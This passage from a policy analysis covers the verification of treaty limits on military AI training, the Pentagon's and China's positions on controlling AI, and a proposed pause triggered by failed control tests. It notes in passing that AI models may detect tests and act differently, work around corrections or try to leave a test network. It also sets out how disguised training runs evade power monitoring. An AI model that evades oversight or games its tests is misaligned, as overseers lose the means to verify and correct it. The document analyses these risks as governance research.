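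| Taps on the connections between chips | Classified data in transit, unless a sealed machine analyzes it | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors, plus re-running samples of work | How busy the site is; re-running also needs code and data | Simple meters exist; the analysis needs research |
| Whistleblower programs | Whatever an employee decides to tell | Possible now, reliability unclear |
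| Interviews | Staff identities, and anything that slips out | Possible now, reliability unclear |
| National intelligence | Whatever a rival's spies can obtain | In use already, but hard for other countries to check |

The verification methods that are ready to use depend mostly on people, and a classified program controls its people more tightly than a company does. The methods that could best protect secrets are the least mature. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that governments can often make up for immature technology by granting more access. Inspectors who are allowed to read all the code running on a cluster don't need sophisticated sensors. A company might agree to that access, but a defense ministry would have to reveal the information it most wants to protect.

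### Finding the chips

Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centers. Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors could record each new chip there and later confirm that it was where its owner said. Scher and Thiergart think governments could start registering chips and physically counting them within a year. A rival would learn from the registry how much computing power each base has, which is a real loss, but the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a comparable one when they exchanged the locations of their nuclear weapons bases.

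Chips already in use are harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI has identified the data centers that house about 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, but hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner. It searched only for large sites and used only public sources, so governments could do better.

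Satellites reliably detect data centers that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. At the speeds assumed earlier, a cluster of 5,000 H100s, which satellites might miss, could reach the Scher draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP in 56 hours. The draft also requires states to declare any cluster larger than 16 H100s. Satellites can't verify compliance with that rule, because an army could put a few thousand chips in an ordinary building on a base.

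Engineers have proposed verifying a chip's location by timing its replies to servers around the world. Scher and Thiergart think this would take two to four years to develop. The method would be of little use for classified clusters, because their owners isolate them from outside networks.

The remaining option is to rely on spies and informants. The Carnegie Endowment (2014) describes how intelligence agencies and international inspectors complement each other. Agencies are better at finding the first signs of a secret program, while governments accept inspectors as legitimate and let them into sites to confirm or disprove an accusation. This requires agencies to share what they know, as they did more often during the IAEA's investigation of Iran, but sharing risks exposing their sources. An agency with one informant inside a Chinese military laboratory might say nothing rather than risk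 losing the informant.

### Telling training from ordinary use

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they need to find out whether anyone is using them for training. Power consumption is a clue because it rises and falls regularly during training. About once a second, thousands of chips draw a lot of power as they calculate together, then pause to exchange results. Power use doesn't follow this regular cycle when chips are answering users' requests.

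Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe to the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and took ten million readings a second. Their method distinguished training from ordinary use and from non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, including on previously unseen models. Inspectors at a military site are unlikely to be able to attach a probe to every chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, therefore studied a meter on a whole building's power supply, which inspectors could install and guard without touching the computers.

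In simulations, the method caught at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs in five minutes, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The best disguise tested hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute periods, but over a whole day the method still caught at least 87 percent of disguised runs. In small-scale tests, the disguise also required 93 to 267 percent more computation to train an equally good model. A state might well accept that for a model it thought decisive. At a limit of 10^24 FLOP, the disguise would add days of computing on a large cluster.

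The results are promising, but nobody has tried the method on a real data center, and other machinery with a similar cycle can trigger false alarms. Kimpson and colleagues set a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent for the full-day test. At that rate, one site tested daily would produce a false alarm about every three years, and a hundred sites would produce one about every ten days. Inspectors would need a routine way to resolve alarms without searching a secret building each time.

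*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) shows that counters already built into chips can do a similar job without adding overhead. Kimpson and colleagues cite one such method that was 98.2 percent accurate when operators were honest, but its accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 percent on the hardest cases of disguised work. The operator also controls these counters, so a suspicious rival would trust them less than a meter of its own.

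A training rhythm doesn't reveal how large a run will become, and the Scher draft permits small runs. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) addresses this by calculating the most hidden computation consistent with a given power record. Reinforcement learning is harder to recognize because the model spends much of the run generating outputs, as it does in ordinary use.

Even a power meter at a military site could reveal when analysts were unusually busy, perhaps because an operation was about to begin. An information barrier would help. The meter could sit in a sealed box that analyzed the readings and reported only whether it had detected AI training.

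Inspectors could also make large training runs impractical by limiting the connections between chips. Training needs fast links among thousands of chips, while a group of about a hundred chips can answer text requests with only a slow link to the rest of the building. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of 128 chips and think governments could set this up within a year, using existing network equipment, cameras and visits. Inspectors wouldn't need to see any code. But the slow links might not carry enough data for images and video, and armed forces want AI partly to analyze drone footage.

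The groups would also have to be smaller to enforce the Scher draft's cap. At the draft's assumed speeds, 128 H100s could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in 90 days without an outside connection, while a group of 16 would need two years. Better methods of training across slow links would weaken the restriction whatever the group size.

### Inspectors and protected records

Inspectors can already visit data centers, count chips and install cameras. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable today, but labor-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. Cameras fill some of that gap, and can be aimed at the chips and doors while keeping screens out of view. If nothing else works, inspectors can watch the owner switch the chips off and check that they stay off. This exposes almost nothing, but the military loses computing power it wanted to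 keep.

Scher and Thiergart propose a compromise for checking chips that are running. An inspector would read the code once while recording the power use of the approved work. Afterward the inspector would watch only the power readings and ask to see the code again if the readings changed. This would limit the code's exposure to short visits, though a military that updates its models every few weeks would need many of them.

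Inspectors could check a classified program without anyone reading its code if the site kept an encrypted log of everything its chips had done, detailed enough to repeat any part of the work. Inspectors would pick segments at random, a separate computer would rerun them, and the results should match the log. If 5 percent of the segments were false, 60 random checks would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

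The second computer would have to handle classified code and data without leaking them. Baker and colleagues suggest a small cluster inside two layers of security. The inspectors would supply and guard the machines, while the inspected state would control the room around them and ensure that only a brief verdict left it. This is a larger version of an information barrier, and it raises the same question of who built the equipment. No such cluster exists yet, but Scher and Thiergart estimate that re-running could be ready in one to five years.

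Chips could also sign their own records using built-in security features, which would give the most precise account of their work. But individual researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken such features, and the attacker here would be a state with physical possession of the chips. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion. Devices outside the chips would be easier to trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording evidence of what passes between a data center and the outside world, without needing a processor that both sides trust. At a military site, that traffic would include officers' questions and the model's answers, so the evidence would need protection.

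Even good records leave some computing unexplained. Chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so a training run that theoretically needs 10^25 operations may use 1.5 × 10^25. The difference, 5 × 10^24, is five times the Scher draft's cap of 10^24. Over a year, a cluster of 100,000 H100s could perform about 3 × 10^27 operations. Inspectors who had only these records would have to account for all but 0.03 percent of that computing to rule out a hidden run of 10^24.

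Baker and colleagues don't promise such precision for their scheme, which they designed for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Five thousand H100s running for three months would perform about 4 × 10^25 operations, forty times the draft's cap. Their methods therefore suit a higher limit than the one Scher and colleagues want.

A military site that did no training would be easier to check than one that did a permitted amount, because any training would be a violation. A ministry could use its operational clusters only for running models, with slow links between small groups of chips, and move its permitted training to a separate site with few other secrets. Coe and Vaynman's reasoning supports this arrangement. The ministry would still have to bring classified training data to the inspected site or do without it.

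### People who know

Building a leading model takes many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors in the technical paper for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. If each of 300 people had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be about 95 percent. With 30 people, it would be 26 percent.

A secret military program could limit leaks by choosing loyal staff, telling most of them little about the whole project, and prosecuting anyone who talked. The Soviet biological weapons program employed far more people than an AI laboratory, yet Western governments had no defector from it until 1989. As AI takes over more of the research, a program will need fewer people who understand what it is doing.

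Baker and colleagues propose regular private meetings between employees and inspectors, with rewards for reporting violations and an agreed list of questions to protect other secrets. In a classified program, a government would first have to change its laws to let employees answer those questions. Interviewers might also learn which scientists matter most, and a rival could try to recruit those scientists.

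Coe and Vaynman suggest that neutral inspectors could ease the tradeoff if they reported only whether a state was complying. Iraq's experience shows why a government might doubt their neutrality. The Scher draft relies on inspectors who represent the United States and China, so an American officer would have to assume that anything the inspectors saw could reach Beijing.

### How quickly would a FLOP limit become outdated?

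All these checks would be wasted if training runs below the limit became dangerous, which could happen quickly because training methods keep improving. Scher and colleagues assume that training efficiency triples each year, while Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), estimate that it grows about sixfold.

A threefold annual gain compounds to 27-fold over three years, and a sixfold annual gain compounds to 216-fold. The table applies both to a limit of 10^24 FLOP.

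| Yearly gain in efficiency | What a 10^24 run in three years would equal with today's methods | Limit needed in three years to hold capability steady | Time to reach that lower limit on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP | 27 days |
| Sixfold | 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP | 4.6 × 10^21 FLOP | 3.4 days |

At the sixfold rate, within three years a legal run could match or surpass most of the Claude models released in 2026. According to Kaplan, those models used no more than 10^26 FLOP. At the threefold rate, this would take more than a year longer, though a legal run could match the models that used much less compute sooner.

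The last column is worse for inspectors. After three years of sixfold annual gains, the largest cluster a state may leave undeclared could train a model in less than four days that would take it two years today. That training run would be too small to be monitored at all under the Scher draft.

These projections probably overstate the drift under a working treaty. Both rates come from years when researchers could publish freely and run ever larger experiments, and the Scher draft would restrict that research. In a classified laboratory, though, an experiment on a few chips draws little power and needs only a few people, so inspectors would have to rely on informants.

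*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes that experts regularly revise the limit. They could lower it whenever a model reached a given score on a broad set of tests with less computation than earlier models. The European Commission can already update the EU's FLOP threshold without a full vote of the European Parliament.

Having a panel of experts revise the training limit every year would work better for companies than for armed forces. A defense laboratory that discovered a more efficient training method would have strong reasons to hide it, so the panel would have to base the limit on civilian models and might set it too high. Armed forces would also resist letting the panel shrink their permitted programs each year.

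Lowering the limit would also make inspection more intrusive. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could still control known sites and new chips under a lower limit, but that finding hidden clusters would be the first task to become unworkable. More military buildings would come under suspicion, and each search would risk exposing secrets to catch a smaller violation.

Baker and colleagues doubt that any verification system could hold back a particular level of AI capability indefinitely, but they think one could give governments time to understand new systems and prepare defenses before those systems spread. A defense ministry would have to decide whether the extra time was worth the secrets inspectors might learn, which it couldn't take back if the treaty later failed.

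## Does the military demand for controllable AI create common ground?

Armed forces dislike weapons they can't control, because such weapons can kill the people who fire them. A commander needs a drone that attacks only the targets he chose and an AI adviser that doesn't pursue its own aims. Safety advocates want governments not to build AI that nobody can control. On a hopeful view, these interests are the same, and a defense ministry could accept a training limit as one more safety rule even if it isn't worried about human extinction.

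Documents from both Washington and Beijing give some support to the view that military demand for controllable AI creates common ground. But a military can refuse to field a system it can't control and still keep training larger ones until it has one it can control.

### What the Pentagon requires

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which Deputy Defense Secretary Ashton Carter signed in November 2012. It covers weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Its purpose is to reduce failures that lead to "unintended engagements," meaning attacks on something the operator did not intend to hit.

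The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023. According to the Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*, designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," and a weapon must have performed reliably under realistic conditions. If a weapon can't keep an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop the attack or get an operator's input. Senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The department's ethical principles for AI, adopted in February 2020, require that people be able to deactivate a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways.

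Safety researchers want much the same for AI in general. But when the revised directive came out, the trade publication Breaking Defense reported that it does not prohibit developing any particular weapon. The revision added a flowchart and a working group to help officials, but Breaking Defense found no major new limits on development. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the Pentagon for keeping the 2012 wording on human judgment without clarifying it. "Appropriate" human judgment could mean that an officer approves every shot, or that she releases a drone over an area and lets it choose its targets.

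President Trump set a broader standard in June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires AI for the armed forces and intelligence agencies to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable," and defines each term. A system is steerable if people can shape its internal behavior so that it pursues given objectives, and controllable if they can monitor and correct its operation and outcomes.

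Those definitions are close to what AI researchers mean by alignment and oversight, but they leave out the case that worries researchers most, a system that recognizes when people are monitoring it or works around their corrections. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, interprets the standard as requiring AI that follows the commander's intent and that people can stop as soon as it goes wrong. It cautions that a standard's value depends on how well people can check whether systems meet it.

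Trump gave agencies 120 days to submit common methods for testing AI and told them to prioritize research on steerability and controllability. He also gave the defense secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. The update was still pending in late July, when *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) discussed the lack of agreement on what an autonomous weapon is. The Pentagon does not appear to have published the update since.

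Trump's memorandum also removed some checks. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), it replaced a Biden administration memorandum, keeping the language on human accountability but dropping the layers of review before deployment. Under Biden, a civilian standards institute tested frontier models for companies that volunteered them. The national security agencies will now do their own testing, so outsiders will probably see fewer of the results.

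Trump also did not make control a condition for building larger models. The same memorandum promises a "decisive and enduring AI advantage" over every adversary and plans high-security computing centers for the next generation of AI systems. It also allows agencies to develop AI internally when commercial products don't suit them.

### How well does the Pentagon meet its own standard?

Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO) found in an October 2026 audit that only three of ten posts in the Pentagon's responsible-AI office were filled, as Oliverio reported. Officials told the auditors they were unlikely to fill the other seven while their office was being reorganized, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a summary of the audit. The council that coordinates this work across the armed forces did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. By April 2026, 29 of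 the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were incomplete.

GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each. The Marine Corps replied that tools for checking AI were not available on its classified systems. The Air Force said that suppliers' models did not reveal enough about their data or algorithms. Three of the ten were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor their system's output, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). A system that nobody monitors does not meet the June memorandum's definition of controllable.

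GAO reviewed only ten of the 378 projects the Pentagon had reported, which is too few to describe the whole department, and it does not generalize from them. Nine of the ten had established oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to do so, and the Pentagon accepted both of GAO's recommendations. Still, the vacancies and the council's long silence make it hard to believe that the department treats control as urgent.

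Weapons testing has a similar gap. In June, GAO reported that the Pentagon's independent testing office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 fast-tracked programs, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. Many of the weapons in those programs don't involve AI, but autonomous weapons developed in a hurry could get just as little oversight.

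The department has moved faster on adoption. On September 30 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to unify military drone operations (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Two months later an internal memo set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). American commanders want AI they can control, but so far the Pentagon has put more effort into getting AI quickly, as Hegseth's January memorandum ordered.

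### Party command and human control in China

China's armed forces answer to the Communist Party, and recruits swear to obey its leadership. A military AI that followed its own judgment would therefore be a political threat as well as a military one. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) notes that Beijing assesses AI risks partly by their effect on the security of the Party and its rule.

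Chinese officials often speak of human control. China Daily's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Jiang Bin, a defense ministry spokesman, said people must keep control of all AI weapons to avoid "technological runaway." He was answering a question about the Pentagon's demand that American companies allow unrestricted use of their models, so the remark was also an easy way to criticize Washington. An essay on the website China-US Focus describes a more specific fear, that AI could speed up a battle beyond commanders' control and turn an isolated incident into a wider clash.

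In November 2026 Qiushi, the Party's theory journal, went further. Its essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better ones, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

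The Qiushi essay matters because it describes a danger in the technology itself, which would apply to China's laboratories as well as America's. It also makes the subject safer for Chinese officials to raise. But a journal article doesn't commit the army to anything, and a year earlier the Party's leaders had called for faster work on intelligent combat forces. Leaders who fear disobedience may also welcome AI that follows orders more reliably than officers do.

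### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In November 2024 President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the most specific commitment the two countries have made on military AI. Breaking Defense (2025) published a proposal that the two countries extend the commitment to other nuclear powers and work out how to implement and verify it. Verification would be difficult because inspectors would have to examine the command systems that nuclear powers guard most closely.

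Talks then lapsed. China raised AI as an area for cooperation when Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, but nobody followed up, according to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (CNAS, 2026). Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) records that the two presidents agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a government dialogue on AI.

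Before Xi visited Washington that September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. American officials proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. Lonergan compares the two governments' accounts of the presidents' meeting. The American account announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a communication channel for SI incidents. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general. The Chinese account described continuing talks on risks and benefits, and affirmed that AI must remain under human control.

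Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved." AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent also wanted American laboratories to keep their lead and said the agreement was unrelated to competition between the two countries.

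Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how it would work. The agreement covers far more than the 2024 understanding but is much vaguer. "Major" could exclude most drone strikes, and an officer who approves a list of targets drawn up by AI is "involved." Claude helped generate roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran campaign. One officer reviewing them all in 24 hours without a break would have had 86 seconds for each target, and ten officers sharing the work would have had about 14 minutes.

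### The summits and the UN talks

Major powers' support for wider declarations has shrunk. The United States and China both endorsed a call to action at the first summit on responsible military AI, held in The Hague in 2023. The Dutch hosts did not invite Russia. At the second summit, in Seoul in 2024, the United States endorsed the final document and China did not. At the third, in A Coruña in February 2026, both countries declined to sign the declaration. China's delegate, Li Chijiang, still used that summit to promote what Beijing calls "human-centered military artificial intelligence," according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

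Russia does take part in the UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva. In 2019 the participants, including the United States, China and Russia, accepted eleven guiding principles, one of which is that people remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. The three powers disagree about what rules should follow. American diplomats have preferred existing law and voluntary good practice to a new treaty. China supports a ban on a very narrow class of weapons. Russian diplomats accept the idea of human control but want each state to decide how to exercise it, and they oppose new binding rules.

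Robin Geiss, who directs the UN's disarmament research institute, considers a global convention on military AI unrealistic for now, the South China Morning Post reported. He thinks countries broadly agree that humanitarian law applies to AI weapons, that people must control the use of force, and that AI should stay out of nuclear command. The table lists what governments have committed to.

| Commitment | Written down? | Binding? | Verified by others? |
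|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2012, revised 2023) | Yes | On the Pentagon, which can rewrite it | No |
| US memorandum on AI in national security (June 2026) | Yes, with a classified annex ordered | On US agencies, until a president replaces it | No |
| UN guiding principles on autonomous weapons (2019) | Yes | No | No |
| Human control over nuclear use (Biden and Xi, 2024) | In official accounts of the meeting | No | No |
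| US-China dialogue and incident channel (September 2026) | In official accounts of the meeting | No | No |
| Human role in major military action (November 2026) | No, Bessent described it in an interview | No | No |

None of these commitments limits training. A defense ministry could train a model with 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the cap in the Scher draft, and still comply with all of them.

### Controllable by whom?

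Defense ministries and safety advocates mean different things by control. Safety advocates ask whether any human can correct a system, while a defense ministry wants to be sure that its own chain of command can and that nobody else can.

Trump's June memorandum makes that second requirement explicit. Agencies must ensure that no company or adversary can, without the federal government's knowledge and approval, disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that troops depend on. The White House summary described the rule more broadly, as applying to any entity, "commercial or otherwise." After its dispute with Anthropic, the administration wanted to keep any supplier from switching off a model during a war.

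This rule doesn't directly conflict with a cap on training, because troops can't depend on a model that doesn't exist yet. A treaty could also count as federal approval, since the government would have signed it. Enforcement is the difficulty, because under the Scher draft a ministry might have to turn off chips that were serving units in the field, or accept the shutdown switches that Scher and colleagues mention. An American official would see a switch that a rival controlled as what the memorandum forbids, and a Chinese official could object that it gave a foreign power authority over the Party's army.

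Control over a military AI is also worth less to a rival than to the state that owns it. A Chinese general may worry about an American AI that escapes everyone's control, but one that perfectly obeys American commanders could worry him more. If engineers made AI reliably obedient, the shared danger of losing control would shrink, but the rivalry would remain. Under the decision rule introduced earlier, that change could lead a government to refuse a limit it would otherwise have accepted.

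The military's demand for control supports a training limit only while officials doubt they can control the next model. They have reason to doubt it, because leading developers' models often acted outside their instructions in 2026. But defense officials tend to respond to doubt by ordering better engineering, as Trump did in June, and they will see research on control as a substitute for a limit.

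### Would better control mean more military AI?

The Pentagon presents its safety work as a way to field AI faster. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* explains that the department's responsible AI program aims to speed adoption by building trust and overcoming hesitation. The office with seven vacancies is responsible for accelerating adoption through testing and monitoring, and for simplifying rules that get in the way.

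It is reasonable for soldiers to use any one AI system more once it has proved reliable, but the total risk can still grow. As a hypothetical example, if an AI targeting system makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 uses and a commander uses it 10,000 times a year, he can expect ten such errors a year. If engineers halve the error rate and he then uses it 40,000 times a year, he can expect twenty.

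A system can also work as designed and still not be safe for both sides. CNAS (2021) warned that combat could become too fast for commanders. Even if each army followed its own rules on human judgment, a person might have no time to stop an escalation.

Military testing also assumes that a system behaves in the field as it does on the test range, which may not hold for advanced models. If a system completes 300 independent trials without a failure, an engineer can be about 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below 1 percent. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. Both estimates apply in the field only if the assumption holds. A missile's guidance software can't detect that it is being tested, but a frontier model may detect a test and act differently during it.

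### Can confidence-building lead to limits?

Lonergan evaluates the September arrangements as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps by which rivals share information to make accidental conflict less likely. She does not regard them as arms control because they would not restrain AI development, change the balance of power or include any enforcement. She thinks the Cold War record can help predict how they will work, though both AI and relations with China raise new problems.

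The incident channel closely resembles a September 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to inform each other immediately of any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. They negotiated it in the same talks that produced the ABM Treaty eight months later, so their diplomats were working on notification and arms limits at the same time.

The sequence took longer in Europe. In 1975 a conference in Helsinki asked governments to give 21 days' notice of exercises with more than 25,000 troops, and to invite observers if they wished. An agreement reached in Stockholm in 1986 lowered the threshold to 13,000 troops, doubled the notice to 42 days, and required each country to accept up to three inspections a year. American officers inspected a Soviet exercise in August 1987. In 1990 a treaty limited the tanks, artillery and aircraft that the two alliances could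 keep in Europe.

That history shows that modest notices can be followed by inspections and then limits, and that armed forces can get used to foreign officers on their training grounds. It doesn't prove that the notices caused the limits. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985 and changed Soviet policy on inspections, and without him the Helsinki notices might never have led to inspections or limits. The process also took 15 years, which is far too long for a technology whose training methods improve several-fold each year.

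A channel can fail in a crisis. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. To use a channel for AI incidents, the two sides would also have to agree on what counts as an incident. Experts who have met in an unofficial dialogue since 2019 found that they needed separate American and Chinese glossaries of AI terms to understand each other, according to Brookings, the American think tank that helps run the dialogue. Washington has since adopted a new name for AI, which has made shared terms harder to agree on.

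Members of that dialogue have looked for places to start. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Sisson developed a way to rank the dangerous situations the two governments should address first. Xiao (2025), responding in the same publication from Tsinghua University in Beijing, praised the effort and agreed that the two countries have a special responsibility, but warned that their rivalry gets in the way of genuine dialogue. The Center for American Progress urged both governments to expand the official talks beyond the use of AI to include loss of control and ways to moderate the speed of AI development.

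### A pause triggered by failed tests

A rule that armed forces already apply to weapons may be the most promising link between the military demand for control and limits on training. Directive 3000.09 requires the Pentagon to show that a weapon works before fielding it. A treaty could move that check earlier by requiring a state to show that it can control its current model before training a much larger one. Geiss has suggested a similar idea, a moratorium on crossing technical thresholds that scientists would define, and would like the United States and China to discuss it.

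Such a rule could work in four steps:

1. The two governments agree on a set of control tests. These might check whether a model stops when told to, accepts changes to its instructions, stays inside a closed network and reports its own mistakes.
2. Each government runs the tests on its largest model and records a digital fingerprint of the model, a number computed from its parameters that changes if anyone alters them.
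3. If the model passes, the government may train a new one with up to three times as much computation.
4. If it fails, the government trains nothing larger until a model of the same size passes, and tells the other side through the incident channel.

Under this rule, if a ministry's 10^25 FLOP model passed its tests, the ministry could train one of 3 × 10^25 FLOP. If the new model tried to leave its test network, the ministry would have to stop at that size until it solved the problem. This development-based limit would bind the armed forces, but it would be triggered by a failure that commanders already consider unacceptable.

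The tests could use harmless tasks, so they would expose less than an inspection of classified work. Inspectors would still need to count operations and look for hidden clusters, which would be difficult at military sites. Each side would also need to verify that the other had run the tests honestly on the right model, perhaps by supplying some of the questions and watching the results from a sealed computer.

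A government that graded its own model would be tempted to pass it, and engineers could train a model to do well on the tests without making it easier to control. When a model can recognize tests, a pass is weak evidence even if everyone is honest. Shared methods for controlling AI might also help a rival build more obedient weapons. Because both sides could keep tripling the size of their training runs, the leader would stay ahead, which Beijing would dislike. Scher and colleagues, whose cap is well below these sizes, would probably consider the arrangement too permissive.

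The two governments could try the first step without a treaty. The test methods Trump ordered in June were due within 120 days, and the memorandum allows agencies to publish them where appropriate. The United States could release the parts about control, invite Chinese experts to criticize them, and propose that each country run the same tests on a commercial model before either tries them on a military one.
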